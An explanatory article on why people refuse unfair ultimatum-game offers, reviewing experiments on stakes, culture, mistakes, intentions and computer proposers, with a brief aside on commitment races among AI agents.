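# Why people refuse unfair ultimatum offers, and whether AI agents do the same

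## What is the ultimatum game, and what can a refusal show?

The ultimatum game is a bargaining experiment for two people. The proposer offers a way to divide a sum of money, and the responder accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, each player gets the share offered. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The players do not haggle, and in the standard version they play together only once. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment with the game in 1982. Economists and psychologists have kept studying it since, largely because many people refuse low offers even though they would have more money if they accepted.

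Güth obtained 1,000 German marks at a workshop in 1977 and wanted to study the simplest bargaining situation he could think of, according to *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013). Many bargaining experiments of that time let people talk freely face to face, so physical attraction, earlier acquaintance and impressions of trustworthiness could all affect the result. The ultimatum game removes most of these influences by limiting the bargaining to one offer and one answer.

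Researchers still disagree about what refusals mean. Some attribute them to spite or anger, others to a concern for fairness. Some theorists interpret them as a settled policy of not rewarding exploitation. On this view, refusing an offer costs money at the time, but the policy earns it back because other people then make better offers.

### A pie of 10 and an offer of 2

Suppose the sum, or "pie", is 10 euros, and the proposer offers 2. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 8 and the responder gets 2. If the responder refuses, both get nothing, so the refusal costs the responder 2 euros and the proposer 8.

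Güth and Kocher describe such responders as people who "burn money", and explain why this troubled economists more than the generosity people show in other games. Someone who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player does better by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate) gives up money but increases the total, so a concern for the total could explain the choice. A refusal reduces the total to zero, so neither self-interest nor a concern for the total explains it. Mistakes do not explain it well either. Mistakes that lose little money may be more common than expensive ones, which would produce somewhat more refusals of small offers, but Güth and Kocher judge that people refuse substantial unfair offers far too often for this explanation.

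### Why a payoff-maximizing responder accepts

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction. They work out what the person making the last decision would do, then step back to the decision before it. In this game the responder decides last. If the offer is 2 euros, the responder chooses between 2 euros and nothing, and a responder who cares only about money takes the 2 euros. That responder would also accept 1 euro or 1 cent, and would be indifferent between accepting and refusing only if the offer were zero.

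The proposer foresees all this and offers the least the responder would accept. If offers come in whole euros, the proposer either keeps all 10, because the responder would accept even zero, or offers 1 and keeps 9, because the responder would reject only zero. This argument assumes that both players are selfish and that the proposer is sure the responder is. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, state the full condition, which is that both players maximize their material payoff and that this is common knowledge between them.

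Now suppose a responder will refuse anything below 5, called their minimal acceptable offer or threshold, and the proposer knows it. The proposer gets nothing by offering 4, 5 by offering 5, and only 4 by offering 6, so the best offer is 5. Given that offer, the responder cannot gain by changing the threshold, because a lower one would still yield 5 and a higher one would yield nothing. A pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing their own plan alone. An equal split is therefore an equilibrium, and so is every other division. For example, a responder who insists on 7 gets 7 if the proposer believes them.

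The threat of refusal does not have to be certain. An offer of 2 earns the proposer 8 if the responder accepts, while an offer of 5 earns a safe 5. A proposer who wants the most money on average will prefer the equal split if the chance that the responder refuses 2 is greater than three in eight.

The equal-split equilibrium is weak because it depends on the responder's plan to refuse a low offer. Once the proposer has offered 2 euros, refusing means giving up that money for nothing, so a responder who cares only about money would accept. A proposer who knows this has no reason to take the threat of refusal seriously, and game theorists call such a threat not credible. Reinhard Selten's stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, excludes the equal split because it requires each player's plan to be the best available at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach.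 Only the outcome given by backward induction remains.

In either kind of equilibrium, nobody refuses a positive offer. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe give this as one reason for not assuming equilibrium in their analysis and instead letting players hold mistaken beliefs. Real people do refuse positive offers, and a proposer who cares about money has presumably misjudged a responder who refuses.

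### The act of refusing and the disposition to refuse

A responder who refuses an offer of 2 euros loses 2 euros, whatever their reasons. But a person inclined to refuse such offers won't necessarily end up poorer, because the inclination may affect which offers they receive. A responder known to accept anything gets 1 euro or nothing, while one known to refuse anything below 5 gets 5 euros and never has to refuse.

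A refusal disposition is a lasting tendency to refuse offers below some threshold, even when accepting would pay more at that moment. Whether it earns the responder more money depends heavily on observability, the chance that a proposer knows the threshold before making an offer. If proposers cannot tell a responder who refuses low offers from one who accepts them, and offer both 2 euros, the one who accepts gets 2 euros and the one who refuses gets nothing.

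Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, ran an experiment that isolates this difference. Pairs divided 12 euros, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 and the responder nothing. In the ordinary version, the responder first wrote down a minimum acceptable offer, which the proposer did not see. In another version, the proposer saw the minimum before making an offer, and the responder could not lower it later. In theory, this reverses the advantage, because a selfish responder should demand 10 euros and leave the proposer the same 2 euros they would get without a deal. But responders committed to roughly an equal split, sometimes a little more. In late rounds, almost every pair in this version reached agreement, while pairs in the ordinary version kept losing money to refusals.

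The general idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1956 that a bargainer can gain by giving up some freedom of choice. Commitment here means that an outside constraint or a person's own nature fixes a later action, so that others must take it as given. A delegate with fixed instructions is an outside constraint, while anger may commit a person from within. *Credible Threats* (2025) reports an experiment in which one side could send messages. Threats deterred the other player from taking advantage, and they led to more costly punishment when deterrence failed. The paper explains these results with a model in which anger depends on what people had come to expect.

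When the pie is fixed, the proposer loses whatever the responder gains by committing to refuse some offers. In some other bargaining problems, both can gain. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) analyzes a model in which a responder sometimes has to judge a proposal without full information. The responder would do better by committing to reject proposals in that situation, because the proposer would then moderate its proposals more often. In some of the paper's examples, the proposer gains too.

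Refusal also matters to a worry about advanced AI systems called the commitment race, in which each side tries to bind itself to a demand first so that the other must yield. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who choose purely by expected consequences, without regard to how the situation arose, can get caught in such races. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and themselves give in to credible threats. When two of them divide a pie, the first to commit can take far more than the second. In a one-shot bargaining model with costly commitments, Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, finds that players never commit to demanding less than the entire surplus. But committing first helps only if the other side gives in. Someone who demands 8 out of 10 from a responder who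 will refuse gets nothing, and if the refusal was foreseeable, there was no reason to hurry. The danger is that both sides, unaware of each other's commitments, bind themselves to demands that cannot both be met.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe list spite, reciprocity, inequity aversion, fairness, anger and frustration among the explanations in the literature. Much of the argument is about three of these and a fourth explanation, commitment. All four are consistent with people refusing low offers more often than high ones, but they predict different results when an experimenter changes who made the offer or whom the refusal hurts.

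Spite is a willingness to pay to lower someone else's payoff. A responder who refuses an offer of 2 euros destroys 8 of the proposer's, or 4 for each euro given up. Refusing an offer of 4 euros destroys 6, or only 1.50 for each euro given up. Spite therefore predicts more refusals as offers fall, simply because the same damage costs less. A spiteful responder should refuse as often when a computer draws the division at random as when the proposer chooses it, provided that the refusal takes money from another person. If the other person keeps the money regardless, a spiteful responder has no reason to refuse.

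Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal outcomes, whoever or whatever caused them. Accepting 2 euros leaves the players 6 euros apart, and refusing leaves them level. With this motive too, a random draw should provoke as many refusals as a deliberate offer. In the impunity game, a variant in which a responder who refuses loses the offered money but the proposer keeps their share, refusing 2 euros widens the gap from 6 euros to 8, so an inequity-averse responder should accept. In the ordinary game, inequity aversion and spite are hard to tell apart, because a refusal both closes the gap and hurts the proposer. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe treat aversion to being behind as equivalent to spite in their model. However, very strong spite could lead someone to refuse an equal split, which inequity aversion never would.

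Negative reciprocity is a willingness to take a loss to harm someone because that person acted unkindly. A responder with this motive refuses 2 from a proposer who could have offered 5, but accepts 2 if a computer picked the number or the proposer could not have offered more. Such a responder should also accept in the impunity game, where refusing does not harm the proposer.

Commitment explains refusals by what a lasting tendency to refuse does for the person who has it, whereas spite, inequity aversion and negative reciprocity describe what a responder wants at the moment of refusing. Any of those three motives could produce the tendency, so evidence that responders are angry at unkind proposers is not evidence against commitment.

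This makes it harder to say what the commitment account predicts. If responders refuse out of calculation, they should do so only when a present or future proposer might find out. If a feeling commits them to refusing, they may refuse even when nobody could find out. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* takes the second view. It reports that people refused unfair offers in an impunity game, and at a similar rate in a private impunity game, where the proposer never learns of the refusal. The paper argues that neither inequity aversion nor reciprocity can explain this, but that emotion as a commitment device can. The argument has some force, but an account that allows for both public and private refusals is difficult to refute by observing either one. It needs other support, such as evidence that people who refuse really do receive better offers.

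### Two ways of recording the choice

Experimenters record responders' choices in one of two ways. Under the direct-response method, the responder sees one actual offer and accepts or refuses it. Under the strategy method, which goes back to a 1967 article by Selten, the responder states in advance which offers they would accept, and the experimenter applies those answers to the proposer's actual offer. Some experimenters ask about every possible offer, and others ask only for a threshold. Those who ask only for a threshold assume that anyone who accepts 3 would also accept 4. This holds for most people, though Güth and Kocher note a small number of responders who refuse offers of more than half.

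The strategy method is attractive because it yields more data. Proposers seldom make very low offers, so few responders get to accept or reject one directly. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, illustrate the problem with another two-player game, in which only 5 of 66 first movers passed the decision to the second player. Direct responses would have produced 5 observations of second players' decisions instead of 66.

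The two methods also roughly correspond to the two things distinguished above, since a direct response is an act, performed with the money in view, and a stated threshold is a plan. Players who care only about money should respond the same way under both methods. In *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, Chen and Schonger (2023) point out that real people may not, because their feelings about one possible offer may depend on what they have said they would do about another. In their online experiment, with 50 cents to divide, responders accepted about 20 percentage points less often under the strategy method. The proposers did not know which method applied, so they could not have adjusted their offers to it. In a laboratory experiment with 1 euro at stake, the difference was 18 points after controlling for offer size.

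Other evidence is less clear. Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons of the two methods across many kinds of game. Of these, 16 showed no difference, 4 showed a difference and 9 were mixed. One of the mixed results comes from an ultimatum experiment by Oxoby and McLeish (2004), where the difference for low offers was in the opposite direction from Chen and Schonger's. Under the strategy method, 39% of responders accepted an offer of 2 out of 10, while none accepted it when they faced it directly. Brandts and Charness did not have the data to test that gap statistically. Refusal rates from the two methods cannot safely be compared.

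An experiment by Armantier (2004), which Brandts and Charness also describe, tested whether responders keep to their plans once they see the offer. Responders stated the lowest offer they would accept, saw the actual offer, and could then revise their threshold, with a 50% chance that the revision would count. They revised it 5.9% of the time, most often when the offer had fallen just short. That figure includes the many offers that already met the threshold, so the revision rate among responders whose offers fell short must have been higher.

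## How often do people refuse low offers, and what does it cost them?

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first ultimatum experiment, which began with 21 games between people who had not played before. Each pair had 4 to 10 German marks to divide, and proposers offered 37% on average. Seven of the 21 offered exactly half, the most common choice, according to Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics*. One responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. When the players had some experience a week later, offers averaged 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers.

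Twenty-one games are too few to show how refusal depends on the size of the offer, but later experiments added thousands more.

### From equal splits down to a tenth of the pie

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. The median pie was 10 dollars. Proposers offered 40% on average, and responders refused 16% of offers. Because the offers were mostly generous, the 16% figure understates how often people refuse low ones. It also combines results from the two methods of recording choices. After adjusting for offer size, refusal rates were about 13 percentage points higher under the strategy method. Chen and Schonger also found higher refusal rates under that method in their experiments.

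Individual responses show more clearly how acceptance changes with the offer. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) pooled 1,496 responses from ten sets of experiments that used the direct-response method, leaving out the games with the highest stakes, and fitted a curve for the probability of acceptance. The table gives the curve's values for a pie of 10 euros and what a proposer would earn on average from each offer.

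| Offer (euros) | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average earnings (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 4.68 |
| 4 | 88% | 5.25 |
| 3 | 77% | 5.38 |
| 2 | 61% | 4.90 |
| 1 | 43% | 3.85 |

A proposer facing these responders would do best by offering about a third of the pie. Offering 1 euro instead of 3 would cost the proposer about 1.50 euros on average, even though the proposer keeps 2 euros more whenever the responder accepts.

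The curve is probably too flat. In one of the largest experiments in the pool, responders refused only 4 of 272 offers of half or more, or about 1.5%, compared with 6% on the curve. For low offers, Akdeniz and van Veelen's acceptance rates look high beside earlier summaries. Güth and Kocher describe acceptance as falling quickly towards zero for offers below 20%, and *Social preferences across different populations*, a later review of 96 ultimatum results, describes most responders as refusing offers of 20% or less. One likely reason for the gap is that about 70% of the pooled responses come from three experiments in Slovakia, India and Indonesia, where even the smaller pies could be worth several hours' wages or more. The figures for offers of 4 and 5 euros are therefore more reliable than those for 1 and 2. In an ordinary laboratory game for 10 dollars, around half of responders will refuse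 2 dollars, and more will refuse 1.

What counts as a fair offer also depends on how the players got their roles. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment in which Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the roles before the game. People paid about twice as much to be proposer as to be responder. Equal splits almost disappeared, and responders typically got about a third of the money.

### When the pie is worth months of income

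Refusing 2 dollars may be only a gesture, since it costs so little. To find out whether people would give up larger sums, several economists ran the game in low-wage countries, where a research budget could pay for stakes that were very large relative to local wages.

In *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, Slonim and Roth (1998) had people in the Slovak Republic split sums worth about 2.5, 12.5 or 62.5 hours of the average wage in 1994. The largest was about eight days' pay. Each person played ten games in the same role, each against a different anonymous opponent. Responders refused 25.6% of offers below half when the sum was smallest, 16.0% when it was in the middle and 13.6% when it was largest, so multiplying the stakes by 25 cut the refusal rate roughly in half.

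As the pie grew, refusal rates fell further for clearly unequal offers than for nearly equal ones. When proposers offered between 25% and 40%, responders refused nearly half the time with the smallest pie and about one time in eight with the largest. For offers between 40% and 45%, the refusal rate fell from 23.7% to 4.9%, and for offers just short of half, from 9.6% to zero. Even with the largest pie, responders refused 12 of the 20 offers that gave them less than a quarter. Someone who turns down a fifth of that pie gives up 12.5 hours' wages, compared with half an hour's wages for the same share of the smallest pie.

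This pattern does not appear in the first round alone. In that round responders refused 3 of 14 unequal offers with the smallest pie, 1 of 20 with the middle one and 4 of 15 with the largest, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But the groups faced different offers. Nobody offered less than 30% of the smallest pie that round, while proposers with the two larger pies made five such offers, and responders refused four of them. Most earlier experiments that found no effect of stakes had each person play once or gave no feedback between games, and Slonim and Roth argue that such designs had too little statistical power to detect one.

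Reports differ on whether higher stakes reduced refusals in Lisa Cameron's experiment in Indonesia. The sums to be divided ranged from 5,000 to 200,000 rupiah. Psychology Wiki puts the largest at about 100 dollars, when the average income was 670 dollars a year, so it was worth nearly eight weeks of average income. Slonim and Roth, citing a 1995 version of her paper, report that neither proposers nor responders behaved differently as the stakes rose. Oosterbeek and colleagues cite the version published in 1999 among studies that typically found fewer refusals at higher stakes but likewise no change in the share offered. Even if refusals fell, they did not disappear, since Psychology Wiki mentions responders turning down offers of 30 dollars, about two weeks' wages.

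*Stakes matter in ultimatum games* (List, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) tested the largest stakes, using pies of 20 to 20,000 rupees in northeast India. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026), which reused the design to test language models as proposers, gives the range as 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. At eight hours a day, the largest pie was worth 200 days' pay, so refusing a fifth of it would have cost 40 days' pay. Refusals at high stakes are hard to study because proposers seldom risk low offers, so the instructions in the Indian experiment used wording meant to encourage them. As the pie grew, responders became less likely to refuse the same share, and the refusal rate approached zero for the largest pies.

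However, only 133 of the 458 responses in that experiment came from the two largest pies. Polachek and colleagues cite a 2019 article in which Larney and others warn that the sample was too small to show whether the pattern holds for people in general. They also mention a 2007 study that found the same pattern in Taiwanese data, with both offers and refusals of unfair offers falling as stakes rose.

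Together these experiments show that most people's minimum acceptable offer is not a fixed share of the pie. Many who would refuse a fifth of 10 dollars will accept a fifth of several months' pay. But responders also care a great deal about their share, not only the amount of money. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimated that raising the offer by one percentage point reduces refusals as much as enlarging an average-sized pie by 48%. The average pie in their data was 37 dollars. If a proposer offered 41% of it instead of 40%, the responder would get another 37 cents. Enlarging the pie by 48% and still offering 40% would give the responder another 7 dollars, yet reduce refusals by about the same amount.

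### What people learn by playing again

*The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) combined data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly against different opponents. With experience, responders became more likely to accept high offers and more likely to refuse low ones. They may have accepted more high offers because they learned that refusing them was a costly mistake. But if refusing low offers were also a beginner's error, it should have become rarer with experience. A selfish responder should learn to accept low offers, because refusing one loses money and the responder is unlikely to meet that proposer again and get a better offer.

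These two changes may also explain why Oosterbeek and colleagues found no effect of experience on the overall refusal rate, since a rise in refusals of low offers can offset a fall in refusals of high ones. In Slonim and Roth's ten-round experiment, responders refused offers of a given size about as often late in the session as early on. But proposers gradually learned to offer less in the games with larger pies, where responders refused low offers less often.

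Cooper and Dutcher also found that the larger the offer a responder had just received, the less likely they were to accept a given offer in the next game. After being offered 5 euros, a responder may no longer regard 3 euros as decent treatment, even though it buys just as much as before. The paper compares models in which people care about how money is distributed, models in which they return kindness and unkindness, and models in which they gradually learn what pays. The second kind, based on reciprocity, fits the data best.

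### Refusal outside industrial societies

Most of this evidence comes from students in rich countries. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game with the Machiguenga, who live in the Peruvian Amazon and had little contact with markets. The average offer was 26%, and one of 21 responders refused. The responders largely behaved as backward induction predicts, but the proposers offered more than it predicts.

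Henrich and a group of anthropologists and economists then ran the game in 15 small-scale societies and published the results in 2001. In several of them, responders hardly ever refused, even when offers were low. But among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people often refused offers of more than half. The researchers linked this to local gift-giving customs, in which accepting a large gift creates an obligation to the giver. Refusing could be a way to avoid that obligation, so these refusals shouldn't be counted as evidence of anger at unfairness. People elsewhere sometimes refuse generous offers too. *Why People Reject Advantageous Offers*, a 2004 paper, reports an experiment on this in China.

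Differences in everyday economic life explained some of the variation. *Social preferences across different populations* notes that offers were higher in societies where people had more contact with markets. It also notes that an offer of 30% can seem greedy to someone who expects 50% and generous to someone who expects 10%. If so, a shared tendency to refuse unfair offers could produce very different thresholds in different places.

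A second round of experiments, published in 2006, again covered 15 populations. Responders in all of them were somewhat willing to refuse unequal offers, but how often they refused varied widely. Populations can be compared by their income-maximizing offer, the offer that would earn a proposer the most on average given how responders there behave. According to Akdeniz and van Veelen, this offer was relatively high in the two American groups, students at Emory University and people in rural Missouri. Americans therefore punish low offers more than most of the people studied, and results from American laboratories are a poor guide to how strong the human tendency is. Actual offers were also higher in populations where the income-maximizing offer was higher, so proposers seem to have had a fair idea of what the people around them would refuse.

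It is much harder to say which features of a culture matter. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that, for offers of the same size, Asian responders refused more often than American ones, and responders in the eastern United States more often than those in the west. They tried national measures including individualism, respect for authority, trust, income per person and income inequality, but none predicted refusal. Comparisons of single cities can also mislead. One study found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, and another found the reverse.

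### Could refusals be mistakes?

Since cheap mistakes are likelier than expensive ones, careless selfish people would also refuse low offers more often than high ones. Akdeniz and van Veelen therefore looked for predictions that could tell mistakes apart from other reasons for refusing. They used quantal response equilibrium, a version of Nash equilibrium that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. In it, people choose better-paying options more often than worse-paying ones, but not always. If people care only about money, its standard form gives the probability that a responder accepts a share x of the pie as

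P(accept x) = e^(λx) / (e^(λx) + 1)

The number λ (lambda) measures how reliably people choose the option that pays more. Refusing pays nothing, so it adds e^(λ × 0) = 1 to the denominator. Suppose λ is 8 and the offer is 20% of the pie. Then λx is 1.6, e^1.6 is about 4.95, and the probability of acceptance is 4.95 divided by 5.95, or about 0.83. For the same responder, the probability is about 0.69 for an offer of 10% and about 0.98 for an equal split.

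A lower λ means more mistakes, but it can never make refusal more likely than acceptance. At λ = 0, the responder ignores the money and is equally likely to accept or refuse any offer. At any λ above zero, e^(λx) is greater than 1 for every positive offer, so the probability of acceptance is above one half. Only a negative λ could bring it below one half, and that would describe someone who tends to choose less money over more. Selfish people who make mistakes should therefore accept every positive offer at least half the time.

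To test this, Akdeniz and van Veelen added a constant to the formula:

P(accept x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x))

When β₀ is zero, this formula is the same as the first, with β₁ in place of λ. A negative β₀ means that something other than money pushes responders towards refusing. In the pooled data, β₀ was −1.035, which is significantly different from zero (p < 0.001), and β₁ was 7.463. On the fitted curve, responders accept an offer of nothing 26% of the time, whereas responders who cared only about money would accept it half the time, because they get nothing either way. Responders refuse more often than they accept when the offer is below about 14% of the pie.

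If mistakes are the only reason for refusals, the best-fitting curve has λ = 4.778. At an offer of 40%, the two curves give similar acceptance rates, 87% and 88%. At 10%, the mistakes-only curve gives 62% and the curve with the constant gives 43%. The case against mistakes as the only explanation therefore depends on very low offers, which proposers seldom make, and on a curve that does not fit perfectly elsewhere. Slonim and Roth's results for the largest pie give some support without relying on a curve, because more than half of the responses (12 of 20) were refusals, but the sample is small. Akdeniz and van Veelen also found acceptance below one half for low offers in data from the strategy method.

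Confusion alone can't make a selfish responder refuse low offers most of the time, even if low offers are more confusing because they are unusual. Greater confusion would reduce acceptance of low offers, and in a model that treats each offer separately, it could even break the rule that people accept high offers more often than low ones. But it would only move a selfish responder towards an even chance of accepting.

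### Why zero should be the most common threshold

The second test uses the thresholds that responders state under the strategy method. The proposer does not see the threshold, so a responder who raises it can lose money but cannot attract a better offer. If responders cared only about money but sometimes made mistakes, zero would be the most common threshold, and each higher threshold, up to the whole pie, would be less common than the one below it.

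Akdeniz and van Veelen compared this prediction with data from eight studies, covering 2,545 responders. The number of people did not fall steadily as the threshold rose, and zero was far from the most common threshold. More people named a threshold above 25% and up to 50% of the pie than named one below 25%. Some of the studies asked about every possible offer separately, which allowed a few people to accept middling offers but refuse both very low and very high ones. The researchers used the lowest offer these people accepted as their threshold, and left out people whose answers switched back and forth in other ways.

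The strategy method tends to produce more refusals, so these thresholds may be higher than people would use for an actual offer. Even if they are, mistakes would not explain them, because a selfish person has no reason to prefer a threshold of 40% to one of zero under either method. The result also counts against evolutionary models in which refusing never brings a benefit and survives only through random variation.

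Both tests reject the hypothesis that people want only money and sometimes make mistakes. Some refusals could still be mistakes. Quantal response equilibrium can describe people with any motives, including people who dislike unfair offers and also make mistakes. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that responders weigh the money against something else, either pleasure in refusing an unfair offer or reluctance to accept it.

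## Do people refuse offers made by computers or by chance?

Experimenters can separate inequity aversion from negative reciprocity by keeping the division the same and changing who or what makes the offer. If responders dislike only the inequality, they should refuse 2 euros out of 10 as often when dice produced the offer as when a person chose it. If they punish unkind intentions, they should refuse only the person's offer.

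Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, set two conditions for reading an intention into an offer. The proposer must have been able to make both fair and unfair offers, and must have controlled the choice. An experimenter can therefore remove intention by letting chance decide or by taking away the fair alternative. Earlier economic models differ on whether this should change how people respond. In the inequity-aversion models of Fehr and Schmidt and of Bolton and Ockenfels, only the final division matters. In the model of Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, people reward or punish only intentions, so they should not punish an unfair offer chosen by chance.

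Many experiments use a computer as the proposer instead of dice, which also removes the other person who would lose money if the responder refused. When dice divide 10 euros between two people, refusing 2 euros costs the other person 8, but no participant loses the 8 euros a computer "keeps". A responder might therefore accept a computer's low offer because a computer has no intentions, or because refusing would not take money from anyone else.

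### Offers set by chance

Sally Blount published an early test in 1995. Responders stated the smallest offer they would accept from a person who stood to gain, from a third party who chose the division but did not profit from it, or from a random device. They demanded more from the person who stood to gain than from the device, as we would expect if intentions matter.

Blount also made the device produce low and high offers as often as human proposers did. Otherwise, responders might have been angry at a device that usually gave them very little. The odds affect what people accept. *Procedural Justice in Simple Bargaining Games* (Shor, 2009) cites a 2005 experiment by Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels in which people found lotteries with fair odds but unequal results about as acceptable as a fair division. People may therefore tolerate a bad draw partly because they approve of the procedure,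 not only because they have nobody to blame.

Falk and colleagues find Blount's handling of the odds convincing but criticize two other features of the experiment. Responders facing human offers, but not those facing the random device, also had to decide what they would offer as proposers before they knew which role would count. Imagining themselves as the proposer could make people more forgiving of a low offer, or less forgiving if they had just decided to offer half, so it is hard to say which way this biased the results. In one condition, Blount also told responders that other participants had made the offers, although the experimenters had, and some responders may have noticed.

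Falk and colleagues avoided both problems in their own experiment with 112 students in Zurich. They used the moonlighting game, in which players A and B start with 12 points each, worth 12 Swiss francs. A can give B up to 6 points, which the experimenter triples, or take up to 6 from B. B can then reward A or impose a sanction, and each point B spends on a sanction takes three points from A. If A takes 6 points, A has 18 and B has 6, and B can reduce both of them to zero by spending all 6. B's choice is then nearly the same as that of a responder offered 6 out of 24 points in an ultimatum game, except that B can also impose a smaller sanction.

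In one version, A chose what to do. In the other, an experimenter rolled two ten-sided dice in front of each B, and the result determined A's move. The odds matched people's choices in an earlier experiment, with a 60% chance that A would give points and a 27% chance that A would take them. B players saw these figures in both versions, so they had the same information about A's likely moves.

When A chose to take 6 points from B, B's response reduced A's total by 8.09 points on average, compared with 1.43 when dice produced the same loss. At least a quarter of the Bs reduced both players' totals to zero when A had chosen to take the points, while about three quarters did not punish A when the dice had decided.

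The division itself still had some effect. Falk and colleagues classified 22% of the Bs who faced dice as willing to punish a loss, compared with 55% of those who faced a deliberate choice. Across all of A's possible moves, B's response to each point given or taken was about a quarter as strong with dice as with a human decision, and the effect with dice was only weakly significant. The experiment may exaggerate the importance of intention because B stated a response to every possible move in advance. A referee suggested that people might get angry about an unlucky roll only after it happened, in which case this method would miss their anger.

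### What else could the proposer have offered?

The other way to remove intention is to have a person make the offer but limit their options. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, found that responders refused the same offer at very different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. The proposer chose between two ways to divide 10 points. One was always 8/2, with 8 points for the proposer and 2 for the responder. The other was 5/5, 2/8, 10/0 or 8/2 again, and in that last case the proposer had no real choice.

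Responders refused an 8/2 split (8 points for the proposer, 2 for the responder) 44% of the time when the proposer could have offered 5/5, but only 9% of the time when the alternative was 10/0. A model based only on the final division cannot explain this difference, because the division is the same in both cases. An 8/2 offer is the kinder choice when the alternative is 10/0, but a proposer who chooses it over 5/5 gains 3 points at the responder's expense.

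*There's Something about a Fair Split* used the same four games with 10 coins, and gives a refusal rate for each.

| Alternative to 8/2 | Refusals of 8/2 |
|---|---|
| 5/5 | 47.3% |
| 2/8 | 39.3% |
| 8/2 (no real choice) | 22.3% |
| 10/0 | 18.6% |

The rate for 2/8 suggests that responders do not simply punish proposers for passing up a better offer. Choosing 2/8 would have given the responder four times as much as 8/2, but left the proposer with the small share. Responders refused 8/2 somewhat less often when the alternative was 2/8 than when it was an equal split.

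When the proposer had no choice, responders still refused more than a fifth of the time, a little less than half as often as when the proposer could have offered 5/5. The proposer had made no decision for them to punish, but inequity aversion or spite could explain these refusals.

Experiments disagree most about how often responders refuse a bad offer when the proposer's only alternative was even worse for the responder. *Fairness overrides reputation* contrasts the 9% refusal rate in Falk and colleagues' experiment with almost 28% in an experiment by Sutter.

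If responders judge an offer by what else the proposer could have offered, a proposer benefits from seeming to have had no choice. Falk and colleagues see this as the reason politicians and business leaders so often tell people that "there is no alternative".

### A computer as the proposer

*The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey, 2003) reports the best-known comparison of human and computer offers. Before entering a brain scanner, each of the 19 participants met ten people whom the researchers introduced as game partners. The participants then responded to ten offers that seemed to come from these people and ten from a computer, all for dividing 10 dollars. Each set had five equal splits, one offer of 3 dollars, two of 2 dollars and two of 1 dollar.

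Participants accepted every equal split. They refused about half of the $2 offers from people and about 60% of the $1 offers. They refused the same offers from the computer significantly less often (p = 0.003 for $2 and p = 0.02 for $1). Unfair offers from people also produced more activity than unfair offers from the computer in the anterior insula, a brain region associated with negative emotions such as anger and disgust.

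In *Money talks*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2014) found a similar difference among 28 participants in Beijing, who saw code numbers instead of their partners' faces. The researchers told them that earlier participants had made half of the offers and that a computer had generated the rest at random. Participants refused 34% of the human offers and 18% of the computer offers. These averages include equal splits, which participants rarely refused from either source. When offered 20% of the pie, they refused 60% of the time if they thought the offer came from a person and 34% of the time if they thought it came from a computer.

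Responders in Zhou and colleagues' study refused a third of the unfair offers made by a computer, even though refusing took nothing from another participant. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* therefore overstates the pattern when it says that people refuse low offers only when they believe they are playing a human. Neither spite nor a wish to punish explains the refusals of computer offers. Inequity aversion doesn't explain them either if it concerns only other people.

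The size of the gap in refusals between human and computer offers also depends on the analysis. *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity* used a conventional test and found that its 51 participants refused more unfair offers from people than from computers, with no difference for fair offers. When the researchers analyzed each decision separately, they still found more refusals of human offers, but no longer found that the gap depended on fairness. That dependence matters because someone who punishes unkindness has no reason to refuse a fair offer from anybody, but it is hard to measure when people almost never refuse fair offers.

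### Who loses when a responder refuses a computer?

In a three-person experiment, the difference in how often people accepted human and computer offers almost disappeared. In *Agency matters!* (Alexopoulos, Pfabigan and colleagues, 2013), a person or a computer divided 12, 15 or 18 euros among the proposer, a responder and a third player who had no say. If the responder refused, all three got nothing. Responders accepted 52% of human offers and 53% of computer offers.

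In this game, refusing the computer's offer still took money from a person, the third player. The table compares this experiment with two others in which a computer set the offer. The refusal rates cover different mixes of offers, so only the differences within each row are comparable.

| Experiment | Who else loses if the responder refuses the computer's offer? | Refusals of human offers | Refusals of computer offers |
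|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, unfair offers | No participant | 60% | 34% |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues, all offers | The third player | 48% | 47% |
| *There's Something about a Fair Split*, 8/2 offers | The proposer | 33.2% | 30.5% |

In the experiment with the two-option games, a computer chose for the proposer, who still stood to receive 8 coins. This removed the proposer's intention but not their gain, and refusals fell by less than 3 points. People may therefore refuse fewer offers from a computer because a refusal hurts no one. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* supports this explanation. When a person made the offers as deliberately as before but could not be hurt by a refusal, refusals fell from 33.3% to 6.5%.

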